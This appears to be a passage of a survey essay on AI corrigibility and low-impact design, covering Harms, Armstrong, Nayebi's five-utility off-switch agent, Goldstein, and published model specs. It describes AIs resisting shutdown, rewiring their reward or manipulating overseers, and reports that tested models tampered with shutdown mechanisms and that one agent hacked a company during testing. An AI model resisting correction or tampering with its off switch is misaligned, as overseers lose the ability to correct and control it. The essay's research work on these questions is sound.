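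But this small weight does not make the AI choose B over A. If the operators switch the AI to staples, B is worth $100w$ by the AI's present weights, and A is worth $100(1-w)$. As long as a switch is possible, the AI prefers B only if $w$ is above one half. With a weight of 1%, it would refuse to destroy the world but would still lock in its investment before the operators could change its goal. In this example, preventing a catastrophe takes a much smaller weight on staples than making the AI leave itself open to correction.

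If Armstrong's argument is applied to every goal the operators might later choose, the AI has to care at least slightly about all of them. It then needs a large set of utility functions, like the set used to measure impact. An AUP agent with an auxiliary goal about staples would detect D's disaster because the highest staple utility it could achieve would fall from 100 to −999,000, but an agent with only a general preference for having more choices would not.

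### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that dividing corrigibility into separate requirements misses what unites them. In *0. CAST* (2024), Harms argued that obedience, conservatism, openness about reasoning, willingness to accept shutdown, and low impact all come from one simple property, roughly a desire to help the principal find and fix the agent's flaws. Harms proposed training AI for this property alone and called the approach "corrigibility as singular target". An AI with another ultimate goal, such as curing cancer, would have a reason to resist any correction that interfered with that goal. An AI whose only goal was corrigibility could still try to cure cancer if its principal asked.

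Potham and Harms give several examples of how such an agent would limit its effects. An agent that borrows a dictionary to learn English puts it back on the shelf, because leaving it elsewhere could have consequences the agent hasn't foreseen. An agent that finds a refrigerator door open closes it, because closing the door is easy to undo and spoiled food is not. It also tells the principal, in case there was an urgent reason to leave the door open. Another agent can work almost as well with 80% of the resources it uses, so it considers using less, because the principal can always use the leftover resources later but can't recover them once they're spent.

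In these examples the agent avoids side effects nobody asked for, but it will cause large or irreversible effects if the principal asks for them, as the pantry example shows. Low impact in this sense is a default that the principal can override. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty applies even to a task the operators requested, so the two designs would respond differently to the order to drain the reservoir.

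Harms accepts that corrigible AI would be extremely vulnerable to misuse, and says a superintelligent version must answer only to wise representatives. Potham and Harms also call for technical limits that would block certain harmful actions even if the principal commands them. These limits would have to come from something other than the agent's desire to empower its principal.

The dispute over whether the AI that hurts people every day is corrigible is largely about how to define the word. Turner uses "corrigible" for an AI that lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them, so this AI qualifies. Harms's definition includes the caution that would keep an agent from hurting anyone without being asked. *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024), a response to Harms, proposes narrowing the concept further than Turner does, to a bare minimum, so that researchers can solve the simplest version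 of the problem.

Harms also predicts that training an AI only to be corrigible will make it cautious about side effects too, and that an almost corrigible AI will help people correct its remaining flaws and so become more corrigible over time. These predictions are about behaviour, so changing the definition can't settle them. Potham and Harms proposed testing whether corrigibility lasts as models grow from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen doubted that aiming for corrigibility alone would make an early superintelligence behave better.

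Harms has since become less confident. There may be no series of small changes that leads from an almost corrigible AI to a fully corrigible one, and the last improvements might require a completely different design. Developers may also fix every flaw they can find and still have an unsafe AI.

Harms had also proposed a formula for measuring the principal's power, which turned out to have a disastrous error. Let $f(v',v)$ be the world the AI brings about when a person's real values are $v'$ but their actions express the values $v$. In simplified form, the AI maximises

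$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\bigl[\,v(f(v',v))-v(f(v',v'))\,\bigr],$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are drawn at random from possible human values. The first term rewards the AI for bringing about whatever the person's actions express. The second was meant to subtract what would happen if the actions had expressed some other values.

Suppose a world that satisfies $v$ is worth 1, a world built for unrelated values is worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −1. An obedient AI scores 1 − 0 = 1. But an AI that obeys only when the person's actions don't match their real values, and ruins the world when they do, scores 1 − (−1) = 2. Real people's actions usually reflect their values, so the formula rewards the AI for ruining the world they live in. Harms abandoned the formula but still thinks corrigibility is the best single goal.

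### Whether either property can be defined without human values

Armstrong thinks low impact and corrigibility have the same weakness. Both make sense between people in ordinary situations, but he doubts that either has a precise definition that works for any agent in any situation. He used the yellow-light example to argue this about low impact. For corrigibility, he points out that people's intuitions about proper influence conflict. An AI that optimises for corrigibility can exploit these conflicts, because it has some freedom to choose which intuition to follow.

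He thinks that if the definition of corrigibility leaves out what people care about, an AI that optimises for it will probably sacrifice those things. If the definition includes enough human preferences to be safe, "corrigibility" may no longer be the right name for it. The only version he finds coherent is based on what people's preferences will eventually be, and is meant to keep the AI from rigging the process that forms them.

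Turner agrees that an AI needs to know something about what people value to tell which kinds of persuasion help them and which exploit their weaknesses. But he thinks it may be possible to build agents that have little reason to manipulate people, or whose manipulation does little damage, without solving that problem.

This disagreement is about how an AI built to a formal definition would behave in situations its designers never considered. Even if designers need human values to define both low impact and corrigibility, the two properties are still different, because an agent could avoid smashing vases and still hide from its operators.

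Shah questions how useful Turner's analysis is. He agrees that pursuing non-obstruction through low impact or corrigibility makes sense if the danger comes from AIs that maximise the wrong utility function, but he doesn't think this is the best model of the danger. He prefers to ask whether an AI is trying to help, because he hopes an AI could have that property in any environment, while its effects on people's options also depend on the environment. Turner replied that non-obstruction applies to any AI policy, whether or not the AI maximises anything. Shah didn't dispute this, but thought the concept was less useful for the kinds of failure he expected.

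Their exchange was partly about the meaning of "corrigible". Some researchers use the word for any AI that leaves its user in control, or that sincerely tries to help. Turner calls sincerely trying to help "intent alignment" and uses "corrigible" only for AIs that people can actually correct. The substantive question is whether AI systems will behave like single-minded maximisers, whose mistakes produce the spikes that Turner wants to avoid.

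## Designs that combine limits on impact with acceptance of correction

Low impact and corrigibility are separate properties, so designers who want both have to provide for each. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an agent separate utilities for the two and proves theorems about how it would behave.

### Why Nayebi uses several utilities

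Nayebi starts with an impossibility result about agents that maximise the discounted total of a single reward. It concerns worlds with three features:

- Switching the agent off gives it a reward of 0 forever.
- The agent can rewire its reward so that every later step pays a constant, more than twice the highest ordinary reward.
- Some states are disasters for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

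No single reward function meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in all such worlds. The widget robot resists shutdown because it earns nothing while it is off. At a discount factor of 0.9, making widgets is worth 10, while rewiring itself to receive 3 an hour is worth 30, so the robot rewires itself if it can. It also causes a disaster if that is the only way to get a much higher reward.

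The result is narrower than it sounds. Nayebi's own agent also maximises a single number, a weighted sum of five utilities, but it behaves differently because some of those utilities score how it treats the people overseeing it. The incentive to rewire also depends on the proof counting rewired reward as real reward. A robot that judged the plan by its present goal would reject it, foreseeing that after rewiring it would make no widgets.

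### Five utilities and their weights

The agent plays Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, where it and the human may know different things, but it also sends a message, which may be empty. As before, it can bypass the switch and act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human's decision. Its score is

$$U_A=\alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5,$$

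with the weights in descending order. The last column of the table gives weights for an example.

| Utility | How it scores the agent | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 34 |
| $U_2$, access to the switch | Minus any change in the chance that the off switch works | 23 |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
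| $U_4$, low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary utilities | 21 |
| $U_5$, task | Between −1 and 1 here | 1 |

Nayebi bases $U_4$ on attainable utility preservation (AUP), but the formula compares the *expected* value of each auxiliary utility after the agent's move with its expected value if the agent does nothing. This is closer to Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty than to AUP, unless designers choose auxiliary utilities that measure what someone could achieve.

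The weights must also be far enough apart. If the task utility lies between $-B$ and $B$, and $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest impact above zero that the agent can have, the conditions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\alpha_1&>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\\
\alpha_3&>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\\
\alpha_4&>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.
\end{aligned}
$$

In the example, $B$ is 1 and the smallest impact is 0.1, so the third condition requires $\alpha_4$ to be above 20. At 21, avoiding an impact of 0.1 is worth 2.1 points, more than the 2-point gap between the worst and best task results. The first condition requires $\alpha_1$ to be above 22 + 10.5 + 1 = 33.5. At 34, the worst possible result of waiting scores higher than the best possible result of acting at once. An agent that waits but lies, has the largest possible impact and fails at its task scores 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10. One that acts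 at once but is honest, has no impact and succeeds scores −34 + 22 + 1 = −11. If $\alpha_1$ were 33, acting at once would score one point higher than waiting in this comparison.

### What the one-step theorem proves

Nayebi concludes that, under these conditions, every optimal policy waits for permission, leaves the switch working, tells only the truth and has no measurable impact. Within those constraints, it does its task as well as it can.

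The conclusion that the agent will wait follows almost directly from the design, because the agent receives 34 points for waiting and loses 34 for doing anything else. The proof shows that the other utilities can't outweigh this reward. The proof doesn't derive deference from a more basic goal, as the original off-switch game did. The agent also has no move that ignores the human's answer, so the rules of the game guarantee that it shuts down if the human refuses.

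Still, rewarding the agent for waiting is better than rewarding it for being shut down, which can lead it to provoke its own shutdown. Nayebi's agent gets the same reward for waiting whatever the human answers, so the reward gives it no reason to push for either answer.

Nayebi's agent also waits even if the human is irrational or poorly informed. This removes the odd behaviour in Garber and colleagues' example, where the assistant did best by sometimes running code without asking. If the assistant can tell the user which type of code it has, the user can approve exactly the two good combinations, and waiting is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If it can't, Nayebi's agent still waits, and the user gets 1 instead of the 1.75 that the best policy would give.

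The claim about truthfulness needs a stronger assumption than the theorem states. The proof takes a policy that sometimes lies and replaces only the false statements. But the agent can't see everything, so it may not know which of its statements are false. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the owners want blue widgets. If it says so, it loses an expected 2 × 22 × 0.01 = 0.44 points compared with saying nothing. If the statement raises the expected task utility by 0.5, the robot makes it, and 1% of the time the statement is false. The conclusion holds if the agent speaks only about what it knows.

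An honest agent can also mislead by omission. Nayebi's agent chooses whichever truthful message leads to the best task result, given how the human is likely to respond. The widget robot could truthfully report that knocking over the shelf would raise output by a tenth, without mentioning the paint. In a 2026 revision of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi answers that the low-impact utility blocks truthful but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. This works only if at least one auxiliary utility depends on what happens to the paint.

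### How strictly the design limits impact

The third weight condition makes the penalty for any measurable impact larger than the reward for the whole task. This can stop the agent from doing useful work. In the earlier factory example, careful work changed the three expected utilities by an average of 0.01, so the condition requires $\alpha_4$ to be above 200. At 201, the robot loses 2.01 points for careful work and gains 0.9. In the many-step version of the game, the robot can propose to do nothing. It then gets its full reward for waiting and has no impact, so it prefers this to making widgets.

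Designers could choose auxiliary utilities that ordinary work doesn't affect, but they would have to know which those are. Another option, from the revision, is to ignore impact below a threshold. A threshold of 0.05 would exempt careful work and still penalise flooding the floor, whose average impact is about 0.32. Nayebi suggests a threshold for cases where the smallest possible impact is tiny and would otherwise require enormous weights.

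The revision also replaces the 2025 version's baseline with AUP's stepwise baseline. The earlier baseline defined doing nothing as leaving the whole world unchanged, so the agent could be penalized for events it had no part in. Nayebi also adds two auxiliary utilities, one measuring the chance that someone could switch the agent off at the next step and the other recording whether the agent's values are unchanged.

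The second addition partly conflicts with corrigibility. It is meant to keep the agent from changing its own values or getting people to change them, but it also discourages the agent from prompting corrections that people would want. Suppose the robot discovers a flaw in its values that its owners would fix if they knew about it. Reporting the flaw would lead to a change that wouldn't otherwise happen, so the low-impact utility penalises the report. The truthfulness utility doesn't make the robot report the flaw, because an empty message counts as truthful. The low-impact utility does protect corrections that the owners are already about to make, because it penalises the robot for stopping them.

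### Corrigibility and benefit

Nayebi also proves that neither corrigibility nor net benefit to people implies the other. In one example, the proposed action is worth −2 to the human and shutdown is worth −1. The corrigible agent waits and tells the truth, but the human always approves the action, so the result is −2. In the other example, the action is worth slightly more than 0 and shutdown is worth 0. An agent that is not corrigible disables its off switch and acts without asking, which leaves the human better off.

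This result is about benefit and doesn't show that corrigibility is independent of low impact. The harmful agent in the first example has the lowest impact available, and the helpful agent in the second may have a large or small impact. The argument for treating the two properties as separate depends on other examples, such as the hidden AI and the robot with a cover welded over its switch.

To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi adds two of Carey and Everitt's conditions, that the human is vigilant and that shutdown leaves people no worse than neutral on average. Both are necessary. Vigilance alone isn't enough, since a vigilant human in the first example would choose shutdown and still end up at −1. But vigilance has to be assumed, because the agent's utilities don't ensure it, and a tired overseer who approves everything gets whatever the agent proposes.

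### Learned utilities and many steps

In practice, developers would have to train a system to estimate the five utilities. Nayebi's second theorem limits the probability that the agent acts without permission, lies or has an impact:

$$P(\text{failure})\le\Bigl(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\Bigr)\bigl(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\bigr).$$

The margins $\Delta$ measure by how much the weights satisfy the three conditions, $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the error in the total score. With the example weights, the margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, so the first bracket is about 11. Keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a combined error of at most about 0.0009, on a score that ranges from −101 to 57. Larger weights widen the margins but also magnify errors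 in the individual utilities.

The abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the *largest* error in any situation, which is much harder to achieve. A learned utility can be accurate on average but badly wrong in a few unfamiliar situations, and an agent that searches for high scores may seek out those situations. The theorem shows that good enough estimates would lead to good behaviour, but not that training can produce them.

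The third theorem extends the result to many steps, where the agent may give up some points now to gain more later. Suppose the robot's owners are about to switch it off, which would end its rewards. Leaving the task aside, it earns 34 + 22 = 56 points for each step in which it waits and tells the truth. If it breaks the switch without permission, it scores as little as −34 − 23 + 22 − 21 = −56 in that step, a loss of 112 compared with waiting. But it can then earn 56 points at every later step by asking for permission as before. At a discount factor of 0.9, those steps are worth 504 points, so it breaks the switch to keep earning the reward for deference. Giving the robot the same reward after shutdown would remove this incentive, but Nayebi's definition of the game specifies only a task utility after shutdown.

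To rule out such trades, the theorem requires the agent to care very little about the future. Each margin must exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5).$$

Nayebi calculates that this is possible only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/3 at best, but that calculation leaves out the weights ranked above $\alpha_4$. The low-impact margin is at most $\alpha_4$, and the other conditions make the sum in brackets more than 4.5 times $\alpha_4$, so $\gamma$ must be below 0.1. A reward two steps away then counts for less than a hundredth of its value, whereas the AUP experiments used a discount factor of 0.996.

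For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. If the total reward at each step must lie between $-K$ and $K$, a safe choice can gain at most $2K$ immediately but could lose up to $2K\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ over later steps. The maximum loss is at least as large as the maximum gain when $\gamma$ is 1/2 or more, so a simple cap doesn't extend the guarantee to patient agents.

Even for impatient agents, the bound on failure grows quickly with the number of steps because it contains the sum of $\gamma^{-t}$. With $\gamma$ below 0.1, that sum is more than a billion over ten steps. The theorem's guarantee of net benefit is weaker still. It requires the task utility to be at least $B$ after every safe history, but $B$ is also the maximum task utility. The guarantee therefore applies only if every safe outcome is already the best possible, and the formula then allows no error.

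Nayebi deals with helpers by stipulating that any agent the first one creates inherits its five utilities. If an attacker removes these utilities, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop). Over a limited number of steps, people can test an agent by simulating it repeatedly. The test in the proof is supposed to check that the agent never misbehaves, but it passes any agent whose estimated rate of misbehaviour is below 25%.

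In 2025 Nayebi called this the first "implementable" framework for corrigibility and suggested ways to measure each utility in a language model, such as testing factual accuracy to measure truthfulness. Nayebi's description in the 2026 revision fits the theorems better. There, Nayebi calls the framework a formal solution for the off-switch game and says it isn't a "turn-key solution for current LLMs".

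### Weights and strict rankings

Large weights only approximate a ranking. Under a *lexicographic* ranking, an agent compares two options by its first utility and looks at the second only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then second. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains why no single number can represent such preferences. Ordinary expected utility assumes *continuity*: if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C is a disaster that must never happen, no such gamble exists, because any chance of C makes the gamble worse than B.

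In one example, an agent travels through a map on which some moves carry a 10% risk of disaster. It gives up a large reward to take the safer of two routes, but when both are equally risky, it takes the one with more reward.

Nayebi's weighted agent would make an uncertain statement to gain one more point of task score if the chance that the statement was false were below 1/44, or about 2%. An agent with a strict ranking would never do this. But a strict ranking can keep an agent from doing its task when risks are hard to remove. If making a widget raises the chance of an accident by one in a billion compared with standing still, an agent that ranks safety first stands still, because the task affects its choices only when two options are exactly equally safe.

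### Other designs with several utilities

Other researchers have combined utilities to make an agent accept correction, but they differ on what the utilities represent. The philosopher Simon Goldstein averages an agent's goals at different times. Another proposal divides an AI into two subagents, one of which has the goal of shutting the AI down. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon have the agent learn a ranking from a person's preferences.

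| Design | What the utilities represent | Does it limit impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Nayebi | Rules of conduct and a task | Yes, with a separate utility |
| Goldstein | The agent's present and future goals | No |
| Two subagents | A normal goal and a goal of shutting down | Only where an effect makes shutdown go worse |
| Benavoli and colleagues | A person's preferences about the task and shutdown | Only as far as the person's preferences do |

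Goldstein's agent has made 500 paperclips and can either keep its goal and make 500 more, or let people change its goal and make 500 staples. Its present goal gives 1 point per paperclip, and the new goal would give 10 points per staple. If it keeps its goal, it ends with 1,000 paperclips, worth 1,000 points. If it switches, the result is worth 500 points under its present goal and 5,000 under the new one. The average is 2,750, so the agent accepts the change.

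It accepts because the new goal is so generous. If a staple were worth 1 point, the average would be 500 and the agent would refuse. It accepts only if a staple is worth more than 3. This also gives it a reason to manipulate people into offering it a goal that is easier to satisfy. Goldstein's first remedy is to give generous goals less weight. If $X$ is the future goal's score after a switch, the agent is indifferent when the weight on its present goal is

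$$\lambda=\frac{X-1000}{X-500}.$$

At 10 points per staple, $\lambda$ is about 0.89, and at 100 points it is about 0.99. An indifferent agent has no reason to seek the change or to help with it. If a staple is worth less than 2 points, no weight between 0 and 1 makes the agent indifferent, and it always prefers to keep its goal.

The second remedy is for the agent to consider future goals only when choosing actions that take little effort, measured, for instance, by computation. Accepting an offer from people takes much less effort than scheming to obtain one. Goldstein acknowledges that the agent might still constantly manipulate people in low-effort ways, and suggests combining the two remedies. But a limit on effort isn't a limit on impact. Pressing a button that drains a reservoir takes little effort, and a long calculation may change nothing outside the computer.

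The two-subagent proposal describes an AI that acts once, learns whether someone has pressed its shutdown button, and then acts again. Both subagents must agree on each action, or the AI takes a default action such as doing nothing. One subagent pursues the normal goal and plans as if the button will stay unpressed, whatever anyone does. The other pursues shutdown and plans as if the button will be pressed. Each therefore expects to gain by agreeing that the button will decide which of them takes control afterwards. Neither has an obvious reason to try to influence the button, because neither sees any way to do so.

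Suppose the widget subagent wants to build a second robot that ignores the button. The shutdown subagent expects a press and prefers the default, so it vetoes the plan. The veto addresses the problem of helpers, which AUP leaves open. But the shutdown subagent doesn't mind spilt paint, so it has no reason to veto the shorter route. The proposal doesn't protect the button or the operators either, and its supporters acknowledge that the AI wouldn't particularly care if a side effect of its work killed the operators.

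Critics raised further problems. The subagents plan using false assumptions, so an outsider with accurate beliefs could win bets against them. They might also attack each other to escape the veto. And if doing nothing fully satisfies the shutdown subagent, that subagent can veto all useful work. Designers could add a limit on impact to the shutdown subagent's goal, but they would then also have to work out how to measure impact.

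Benavoli and colleagues use the person's own preferences. They show that an agent can't be both useful and reliably willing to shut down if preferences about shutdown are independent of the task and of the instruction given. An agent with a fixed preference for staying on will resist the shutdown button, and one with a fixed preference for being off will try to get someone to press it. The preference must therefore depend on the instruction, with staying on better after "don't shut down" and worse after "shut down". Following the instruction must also rank strictly above completing the task. A customer-service agent that learns this ranking stops when told to, however much money finishing a refund case would save the company.

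The paper also covers people who can't compare two options. If developers force such a person to choose, the person may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The agent may mistake this for irrationality, which weakens its reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues therefore allow preferences to be incomplete. None of this limits the agent's impact when nobody tells it to stop. If the person prefers a drastic result, the agent has a reason to bring it about.

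### Rules for deployed models

Developers of language models also publish rules that cover both side effects and human oversight. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its central framework, a "chain of command", determines which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. OpenAI said in March 2026 that this framework also covers agents that have to fill in missing details while controlling their real-world side effects.

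OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the list of changes covers the two subjects separately. One entry made controlling and reporting side effects a "user-level" principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. Another added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction.

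The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that side-effect control was previously a "root"-level principle, which only OpenAI can set. It is now a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the demotion, though it may change little in practice, given what users could already permit. The demotion makes low impact a default that the user can relax, much as in Harms's proposal. Nayebi's agent, by contrast, ranks low impact above its task whatever the user wants.

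Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a similar role. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes it as a written set of principles that guides the models' behaviour and makes their values more transparent. Mowshowitz sees Anthropic as emphasising character and virtue, and OpenAI as setting out rules of action.

Models may not follow the rules their developers publish. CNA reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the revised document, and that an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. In the shutdown tests by Schlatter et al., some models tampered with the shutdown mechanism. Benavoli and colleagues report that most of the models in those tests were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it came from the user, even though the system prompt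 is meant to take precedence.
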